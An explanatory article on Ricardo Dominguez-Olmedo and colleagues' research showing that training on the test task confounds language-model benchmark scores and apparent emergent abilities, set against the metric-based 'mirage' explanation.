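# Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo on emergent abilities and training on the test task

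## What emergent abilities are, and the claim that metrics create them

Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo is a doctoral researcher in machine learning at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examine why some abilities seem to be missing from every small language model and then to appear in large ones. The jump might come from the models' size, from how researchers score them, or from how much the models were trained on that kind of task. The three authors stress this last factor.

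A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that these probabilities fit the text better. This main stage is called pretraining, and a model that has had only this training is called a base model. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good responses. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples into the input before the new problem, and the model continues the pattern without further training.

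Researchers measure abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Most of the evidence on Dominguez-Olmedo's argument comes from two of them. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses would score about 25%. GSM8K has grade-school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. The model has to write out the answer, so it would score almost nothing by guessing.

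Comparing models also requires a measure of scale. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) spent on pretraining, which they estimate as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, has 6.9 billion parameters and saw 0.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (0.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs

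A small model can take nearly as much compute to train as a much larger one if it is trained on more data. By the same formula, training Meta's Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs.

### The definition of 2022

A language model's cross-entropy loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and researchers have traced such curves over more than seven orders of magnitude. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Scores on particular tasks can improve much less smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the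 sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its standard definition. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It follows, in their account, that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of score against scale, the curve stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. Their paper is a survey of published results, mainly on GPT-3 (from OpenAI), LaMDA and PaLM (from Google), and Gopher and Chinchilla (from DeepMind). These are some of the scales at which they place the change:

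| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write intermediate steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (answering questions truthfully) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
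| Word in Context (telling apart senses of a word) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing on MMLU. On another benchmark, Word in Context, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, which misled its developers into suspecting the architecture or the training objective. PaLM, which had the same general type of architecture, later beat chance with roughly eight times the compute of the largest GPT-3.

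Wei and colleagues' central cases come from few-shot prompting, but they also count a technique as emergent if it brings no gain, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting on mathematics problems only at around 10²³ FLOPs. Few-shot tasks especially interested them because, they wrote, pretraining does not explicitly include these tasks. That was a reasonable description of the models of 2022, but if pretraining does include a task in some form, a jump in the score may partly reflect how much of the task each model saw.

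"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" says that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data, architectures or training procedures might bring the ability to smaller models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance, while PaLM scored above chance with only 62 billion parameters and less compute. The paper gives PaLM's training data, which had more code and more text in languages other than English, and its architecture as possible reasons, but nobody had tested the differences one at a time because of the cost. It also suggests future work on how emergent tasks relate to similar data in training, which is close to the question that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later studied.

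They also noted that a scoring rule that gives credit only for exact matches can hide small improvements that add up. They measured the cross-entropy loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. They nonetheless considered scoring rules at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model has no long answer to get entirely right, and because the loss curves did not let them predict where the score would jump.

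### How a metric can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed the point about scoring rules into a full explanation of emergent abilities. They describe these abilities as sharp and unpredictable, and argue that the researcher's choice of metric can produce both characteristics while the model's outputs improve smoothly.

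Their model starts from the loss. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*, so that it equals (*N*/*c*)^α, with *c* a positive constant and α negative. The probability *p* of choosing the right token is then exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer is *L* tokens long and that the metric gives credit only if all of them are right. If the tokens are independent of one another, accuracy is about *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. For an answer of five tokens the arithmetic comes out like this:

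| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

From the first row to the second, the model becomes much better at picking tokens, but its accuracy rises only from almost zero to 3%. On a test of a few hundred problems, the weaker model would most likely score exactly zero and appear unable to do the task. Accuracy then rises to 33% and 77% in the next two rows. The last column shows the same progress more gradually. It corresponds roughly to token edit distance, which is about *L*(1 − *p*) and counts the tokens that one must add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer.

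Schaeffer and colleagues argue that two other factors add to the metric's effect. Small test sets cannot measure very low accuracies reliably, and researchers often have few large models to plot. In three-digit addition, for example, accuracy jumps from 8% to 80% between consecutive models, the larger of which has more than thirteen times as many parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that tokens are not really independent. They defend the assumption by pointing out that the resulting curves look like the published ones, though this match is only qualitative.

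Multiple-choice tests need a different argument, because the model gives only one short answer. The metric is discontinuous because a question earns 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. If three successively larger models give the correct option of a two-option question probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.55, their grades are 0, 0 and 1. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a continuous alternative, the Brier score, which is an old measure from weather forecasting. For two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct answer. The three models score 0.49, 0.30 and 0.20, and lower is better. For more options, the score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true outcome, with the correct option counted as 1 and the rest as 0. A model that spreads its probability evenly over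 four options scores 0.75.

This second mechanism seems weaker than the first. A benchmark score is an average over many questions. If the questions differ in difficulty, models will start to answer some correctly at a smaller scale than others, so the average will rise gradually even though each question is graded all or nothing. The average jumps only if models start to answer many questions correctly at about the same scale, and the scoring rule alone does not explain why they would.

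### The tests of the metric explanation

The first tests used GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned versions, which outsiders could query. Schaeffer and colleagues asked four models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, giving two solved examples in each prompt. Accuracy showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, and the improvement looked smooth. They also generated more test problems so that they could measure accuracy more finely. Even the smallest model then scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as the formula predicts.

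Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. For 4237 + 5487 = 9724, the answer 2724 is one token off but wrong by 7,000. They also point out that the graph of the larger test plots accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look less steep. Both observations are correct, but they bear more on whether the gain is sharp than on whether it is unpredictable. A steep curve is still steep if it can be calculated from a smooth one, and a user who needs correct sums will experience it as a sudden gain, though it won't surprise someone who has tracked the per-token probabilities. The arithmetic tests cannot establish how smooth the curve is between the models, because there are only four and the largest is 26 times the size of the next.

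For other model families, the paper had to rely on published results. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, based on a score that divides the range of a family's results by the typical step from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues think the score's cutoff of 100 is far too strict. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, for example, would score 8.5. A second count avoids this problem by using a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. Exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases on that list. How strongly this supports the claim depends on how common the two metrics are in BIG-Bench overall.

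Schaeffer and colleagues also raise a problem of selection. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a few striking curves could turn up by chance. (Those figures multiply to some 88,000 combinations; the paper gives a million.)

BIG-Bench makes LaMDA's outputs available, which allowed a more direct check. On tasks where LaMDA's score jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. This is the paper's best evidence on multiple-choice questions, but by Berti and colleagues' count it covers only three tasks, one of which had shown no emergence under the original metric either.

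In the last set of experiments, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt abilities. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on a standard set of photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images appeared abruptly. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters and digits, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. A metric can therefore make steady progress look like a jump, but these experiments do not show whether that happened in any particular language model.

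Schaeffer and his colleagues say in the paper that they are not claiming language models cannot display emergent abilities, only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". They accept that other abilities might really appear abruptly. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, and they leave open which metric is best, since people's own judgments of quality may have thresholds. Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public, telling Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence fits the paper's more modest claim better. It is good for arithmetic with long answers but limited for multiple choice, and none of the tests rescored a language model on MMLU, the broadest of the multiple-choice benchmarks on which Wei and colleagues had reported a jump.

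## How training on the test task distorts benchmark scores

In 2022, Wei and colleagues wrote that pretraining did not explicitly include the tasks in their few-shot tests. By late 2023, developers were describing pretraining that did include such material in their technical reports. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task, meaning any use of knowledge about a benchmark's task during training. The test task is the kind of problem the benchmark poses, such as picking one of four lettered answers, rather than its particular questions.

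The teams behind Qwen (from Alibaba), OLMo 1.7 (from the Allen Institute for AI) and MAP-Neo put instruction data into pretraining. Stability AI reworded some of StableLM 2's pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google's Gemma team and Meta's Llama 3 team tried different mixtures of pretraining data and used benchmark results to choose among them. Even if a team adds no practice questions, a mixture may raise the MMLU score simply because it contains more text that resembles MMLU.

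Data contamination is a different problem, in which a benchmark's own test questions get into the training data and the model may memorise the answers. Training on the test task is more like a student working through practice papers than one seeing the exam in advance. Developers can remove test questions from their training data, and benchmark makers can keep questions private or write new ones, but a model can still learn to handle four-option questions from other multiple-choice tests.

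Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors regard contamination as plainly wrong and training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, but users want it to answer questions and solve problems, and much legitimate work in the field aims to close that gap. They also doubt that anyone could enforce a ban, because it is very hard to find out what data a model was trained on. They compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

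Dominguez-Olmedo and coauthors propose giving every model the same training for the test task before evaluating it. Researchers did something similar in the 2010s, when they fine-tuned each language model on a benchmark's own training set before comparing scores. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, few-shot prompting largely replaced this step, and the amount of training models had received for the test task began to vary widely.

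### The study of 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention the practices described above, and asked how much better the newer models did for the same pretraining compute. To estimate this they fitted the following equation to the scores on each benchmark, with a noise term for whatever it leaves unexplained:

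A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing (0.25 on MMLU).
- C is pretraining compute, and c_e is the point of emergence on the same logarithmic scale. Below that point the max(0, …) term is zero, so extra compute adds nothing.
- α is the accuracy gained for each unit of log C beyond the point of emergence. With base-10 logarithms, one unit is a tenfold increase in compute.
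- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute.

If c_e were 22 and α were 0.2, an older model trained with 10²³ FLOPs would score 0.25 + 0.2 × (23 − 22) = 0.45 on MMLU, and a newer model with the same compute would score 0.45 + θ. The equation is a simplification because it gives newer models the same lead at every scale, but it accounts for more than 90% of the variation in scores on both benchmarks. Because models from one family share data and methods, Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors treated each family as a group when they calculated statistical significance.

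Newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, for GSM8K. Each model went through the data three times. This was a small amount of training, since the mathematics data added only about 0.2% even for the Pythia models, which were pretrained on just 0.3 trillion tokens.

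After this adjustment, the gap was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. It shrank because the older models caught up. Many of them had scored at chance level and gained ten points or more, while most newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already trained on the test task.

The result could also have come from fine-tuning settings that happened to suit older models. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors tried five learning rates (the learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model) on each newer model and used the one that gave the best MMLU score, while leaving the older models' settings unchanged. The gap was still only half a point. Giving every model the "same" fine-tuning did require some judgment, however, because several newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, got worse at the standard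 rate and needed a lower one.

They repeated the analysis with other ways of grouping the models. The table gives the size of the gap in percentage points:

| Groups compared | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, split at November 2023 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Base models, split at September 2023 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 15.8 | 0.5 |
| Base models, split at January 2024 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
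| Base models, mainly English data or English and Chinese data | 9.2 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, split at November 2023 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.7 |

Grouping the models by training language gives a different split from grouping them by date. Models trained on both English and Chinese did better than those trained mainly on English, and on MMLU their lead was larger than that of newer models over older ones. A model's date is therefore only a rough guide to how much it trained on the test task, but the adjustment removed most of the gap whether models were grouped by language or by date.

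### Recreating the gap

Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors also produced a gap of this kind on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of the larger old models (those with at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs) on the task data and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. These leads are slightly larger than those of the real newer models, which makes sense if some newer models did not train on the test task. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups further, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

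Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only compute and benchmark score. It was right 65% of the time with MMLU scores and 74% with GSM8K scores, compared with 50% for guessing. After the older models were trained on 64,000 task examples, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52% on MMLU and 53% on GSM8K.

These experiments show that practice on the task is enough to produce such a gap and that the adjustment can remove it. They cannot show that practice caused the gap between the real newer and older models, whose training data is mostly secret.

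The authors address this with a causal analysis. They assume that a model's date influences its pretraining compute and how much it trains on the test task, that compute may also influence the amount of test-task training (a larger dataset may hold more task material), and that all three affect accuracy. Nobody can observe the amount of test-task training directly, so they treat fine-tuning as an intervention that sets it to the same level for every model. Any part of the newer models' lead that disappears after fine-tuning came from test-task training, and any part that remains must have some other cause.

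By this method, test-task training accounts for 7.1 points of the newer models' lead on MMLU (standard error 1.8) and 16.8 points on GSM8K (3.2). The estimated effect of everything else was −0.4 points on MMLU (0.9) and zero on GSM8K (3.2). The GSM8K data are still compatible with a remaining effect of about six points in either direction, so newer models might be somewhat better or worse at mathematics for reasons other than test-task training.

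Fine-tuning every model on the same data prepares them equally only if task training saturates, meaning that more of it eventually stops helping, and if the dataset is large enough to reach that point. Otherwise, a model that started with more task training would also finish with more. Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors cite the fact that older models caught up as some evidence of saturation. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because if newer models were worse in some other way, a remaining advantage in task training could hide it. The method also depends on fine-tuning after pretraining having much the same effect as mixing task data into pretraining. There is some support for this, because the classifier failed to distinguish fine-tuned older models from newer ones.

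### Model families and progress over time

Training on the test task also affects judgments about which developer makes the best models. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a curated collection of datasets that probably contains little task data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web text, which may contain more, and Qwen 1.5's pretraining included instruction data. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better on both benchmarks, and the Pythia models did no better than chance at any size, so scaling them up might have seemed pointless. After the adjustment, all three families improved similarly with compute.

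Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the adjustment also shifted individual models' ranks among the 56, by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K. One model moved 21 places on GSM8K.

To measure progress, the authors plotted the best score at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all models, and calculated the area between the two curves. The adjustment reduced this area sixfold on MMLU, from 0.18 to 0.03, and about fivefold on GSM8K, from 0.42 to 0.08. By this measure, most of the apparent gain in efficiency since November 2023 came from training on the test task. The measure leaves out a practical advantage of newer models. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B for similar training compute, but it is much cheaper to run because it is much smaller.

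### Where the adjustment worked less well

MMLU and GSM8K were old and famous by 2024, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, replaced them that June with harder benchmarks on its public leaderboard, partly because of worries about contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested their models on five of the new benchmarks. They used the models they had already fine-tuned for MMLU and GSM8K, without preparing any new training data. These are the leads of newer models at equal compute, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1:

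| Benchmark | Subject | Before | After | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge, with ten options per question | 0.036 | 0.024 | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.014 | 0.002 | No |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 0.015 | 0.000 | No |
| BBH | Reasoning | 0.025 | 0.015 | No |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics | 0.016 | 0.013 | Yes |

GPQA and MuSR are the most useful benchmarks for distinguishing training on the test task from contamination. The leaderboard's creators considered both uncontaminated, GPQA because access to its questions is restricted and MuSR because it was new. Newer models still outscored older ones on both, and the difference vanished after fine-tuning. The GPQA evidence is limited because the benchmark was so hard for these models that only about ten points separated the best from the worst.

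The adjustment removed only a third of the gap on MMLU Pro and about a fifth on MATH Level 5. Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors suspect that their practice data did not match these tests closely enough. Most of their multiple-choice questions had four options, so the models had little practice with the answer letters E to J, and MATH Level 5 uses far more typeset equations than the mathematics problems in the practice data. They tested the first explanation by randomly removing six wrong options from every MMLU Pro question. The gap then fell from 0.049 to 0.016 and was no longer significant. They ran no such test for MATH Level 5, so newer models may really be better at hard mathematics than older models with the same compute.

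This sensitivity to the practice data is a general weakness of the adjustment. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), which proposes a version of the adjustment based on reinforcement learning, reports that different reasoning datasets can give the same base model quite different scores. The adjustment also takes a lot of computing time. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on high-end H100 processors, while evaluating them took about 400. For many tasks, suitable training data is costly or does not exist, and if a developer has trained on private task data, outsiders may have no comparable data for preparing the other models.

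### Rankings across many benchmarks

If benchmarks rank models differently partly because the models have been trained for different tests, giving every model the same training for each test should make the rankings more similar. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 24 benchmarks with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the resulting rankings with those from testing the models without this fine-tuning.

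They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, this means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, it rose from 0.55, only slightly above the initial average, to 0.84.

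The fine-tuning itself might have created this agreement, for instance by making all the models more alike. The best evidence against this comes from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia, StackExchange and scientific texts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in pretraining. For base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning closely matched the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78, so the adjusted scores seem to reflect differences that existed before fine-tuning. The match was much weaker for instruction-tuned models, at 0.51.

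The researchers also looked for common factors behind the scores and found that a single factor accounted for 70% of the variation in ordinary scores and 86% after the adjustment. This factor rose with pretraining compute. Models ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters should show a strong common factor anyway, so the increase is more informative than the level. The choice of benchmarks may make the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and kept only two that require a model to write out its answer.

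Other groups have found mixed results on whether a base model's score predicts its performance after further training. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) finds only a weak correlation between scores on tests like MMLU and later performance on open-ended tasks. But in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), four base models kept the same order on a software-engineering benchmark after identical fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. This is only weak evidence against the general claim that base scores are poor predictors, because it covers just four models and the base-model test was designed for that kind of work.

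### Choosing data to match the test

Developers can also openly select pretraining data that resembles benchmarks. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Apple researchers scored web documents by their similarity to examples from benchmarks' training sets, trained a simple classifier to predict these scores for the whole collection, and by default kept the top 10% of the text. They removed passages that overlapped with the test questions. Across more than 500 models, training on the selected text matched the accuracy of training on DCLM-Baseline, a leading filtered dataset, with less than half the compute.

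Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had already suggested that models trained on "higher quality" datasets may score well largely because those datasets contain more task data. They named DCLM-Baseline as an example because its filter uses a popular instruction dataset as a model of good text. The Apple experiments partly fit this suggestion, since selecting documents to resemble the ten evaluated benchmarks gave the best scores on them, at some cost to broader abilities. But when the researchers selected documents to resemble 39 other benchmarks, the models still did at least as well as the baselines on the original ten, so some of the gain from such data must carry over to benchmarks it was not selected for. Both kinds of selection count as training on the test task, so the label alone is not enough to judge how narrow a model's gains are.

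Unequal preparation is part of a wider argument about benchmarks, the subject of Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that a worse model may have "crammed better for the test" and recommends fine-tuning every model on the same task data. Hardt also argues that rankings matter more than scores, citing image recognition, where models kept their order from one dataset to another even when their accuracies changed. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* described Hardt as seeing benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

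*Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, treats the problem as a game in which developers decide how much effort to spend on raising their benchmark scores. Under ordinary testing the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one developer could always do better by changing its own choice. If the benchmark's organisers first fine-tune every model for the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality. The organisers therefore need to be able to fine-tune every model they rank, and Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers do not make that easy.

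## Does the jump come from scale, the metric or the training data?

Training every model on the same task data changes the scale at which an ability seems to appear, as well as the rankings. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the older models scored at about chance level on MMLU until pretraining compute reached about 10²² FLOPs, and then their scores rose steeply. Wei and colleagues had reported a similar pattern for GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla.

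To see how much fine-tuning could change this curve, Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors tested these models at several stages of the process and refitted their equation each time to find the point of emergence. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. The line's R², the share of the variation in scores that it explains, is low when scores stay flat and then climb.

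| Benchmark | Task examples seen | Point of emergence (FLOPs) | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.86 |

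The MMLU threshold fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B to roughly that of Pythia 410M, and the GSM8K threshold fell by a factor of about 17. The researchers used accuracy at every stage, so a change of metric cannot explain these results. Snell and colleagues independently found the same kind of shift in 2024.

According to the model sizes and token counts listed in the paper, every older model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs belongs to the Pythia family. Part of the original jump may therefore be due to the change from Pythia's training data to data with more task examples. This cannot fully explain emergence on MMLU, because Wei and colleagues saw jumps within single families, and families such as GPT-3 and Gopher used the same number of training examples for every size. The models within each of these families presumably had about equally little practice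 on the task, and only the largest could score above chance without more. The fine-tuning experiment supports this explanation, since small models began to score above chance once they had practised.

### Knowing the answer and picking its letter

If all-or-nothing grading caused the jump on MMLU, a continuous metric should remove it. Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors rescored the models with the Brier score, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had recommended, and still found a sharp improvement between 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs. According to Berti and colleagues, Du and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Performance still jumped on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese-language benchmark, when they measured it with either the Brier score or the probability of the correct choice.

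The format of the questions offers an explanation. Here is an invented question in the two formats that evaluators use:

- **Multiple choice:** "Which planet is closest to the Sun? A. Venus B. Mercury C. Mars D. Earth. Answer:" The model has to give the letter B a higher probability than the other letters.
- **Cloze:** "Which planet is closest to the Sun? Answer:" The model does not see the options. The evaluator calculates how likely the model is to continue with "Venus", "Mercury", "Mars" or "Earth", and counts the likeliest as its choice.

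The cloze format resembles pretraining, where the data may include many sentences that name Mercury as the innermost planet. In the multiple-choice format, the model must also connect Mercury with the letter B and predict that a letter comes next. A model that has learned the fact can still fail at these extra steps. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that small models have an especially strong bias towards the letter A.

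Such a bias can also keep a continuous metric from reflecting what a model knows. Suppose that a small model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 whatever the question. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, its accuracy is 25% and its average Brier score is about 0.79, slightly worse than the 0.75 of a model that gives each letter the same probability. A second model that knows far more about planets but gives the letters the same probabilities as the first would get the same scores. The Brier score can show gradual progress only if the probabilities of the letters gradually improve.

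Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors tested the effect of format on two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (grade-school questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). Evaluators normally use the cloze format for both, and in that format neither showed a jump, even under plain accuracy. When they rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, both benchmarks showed a jump at around 10²² to 10²³ FLOPs, and it remained under the Brier score.

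Newer models' lead depended on format in the same way. It was small and not significant in cloze format, but in multiple-choice format it was 12.0 percentage points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice data reduced these leads to 1.4 and 0.9 points. On MMLU itself, switching to cloze questions cut the lead from about seven points to less than one. If newer models had memorised the test questions, one would expect them to lead in cloze format too. Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors conclude that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, and do not necessarily know more.

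*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) provides related evidence from one model's training. The model became competent at completing statements of fact after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It became competent at judging whether a statement was true much later. So a benchmark can show a late jump in "knowledge" when the model has only learned another way to express facts it could already produce.

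### A reply from the metric side

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo give a possible answer in a later paper with Schoelkopf and others, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They examined each step in calculating a multiple-choice score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. They started from the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, this quantity had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that those of the available options added up to 1, that share fell to 40%. Converting the result into a Brier score made little further difference, but converting it into accuracy weakened the relationship again.

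The relationship weakens because the later steps also depend on the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If the other three get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly and its Brier score is 0.48. If a single wrong option gets the remaining 0.6, the model answers incorrectly and its Brier score is 0.72. Larger models tend to give more probability to both the correct answer and the wrong ones, and the amount on the wrong ones varies by orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not cancel out this variation, because neither accuracy nor the Brier score depends on it linearly.

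On this view, a jump under the Brier score does not refute the metric explanation, because the Brier score was never enough to make performance predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues say so in the 2024 paper. They can still argue that something smooth underlies the jump, but they have to give up the Brier score as a general remedy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allowed in the first version of their paper, from July 2024, that more complex changes of metric might remove the jump in multiple-choice tests.

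However, the reply does not explain why the formats give different results. Cloze scoring also compares the correct answer with the wrong ones, yet ARC and HellaSwag show no jump in that format. Models' difficulty with lettered options accounts for both results.

### Whether emergence vanishes or moves

In the abstract of the July 2024 version, Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors wrote that instances of emergence "largely vanish once we adjust for training on the test task". In the version for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, they wrote that these instances "disappear gradually as models train on the test task". The new wording is more cautious, though the body of the earlier version already described a gradual change. They also cut a passage granting that emergence may be real for a fixed dataset and metric. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues described the result most exactly in a caption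 on their institute's website, where they wrote that accuracy "picks up at much smaller model scale" after the adjustment.

The threshold came close to the bottom of the range that the researchers tested but stayed within it. Their two smallest models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ and 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train. Both are below the final MMLU threshold of 5.6 × 10²⁰ and the GSM8K threshold of 5.8 × 10²⁰, which the July 2024 version gives after 1.6 million examples. With only two models on the flat part, the threshold's exact position is uncertain, and no smaller models were available to show whether more training on the test task would lower it further.

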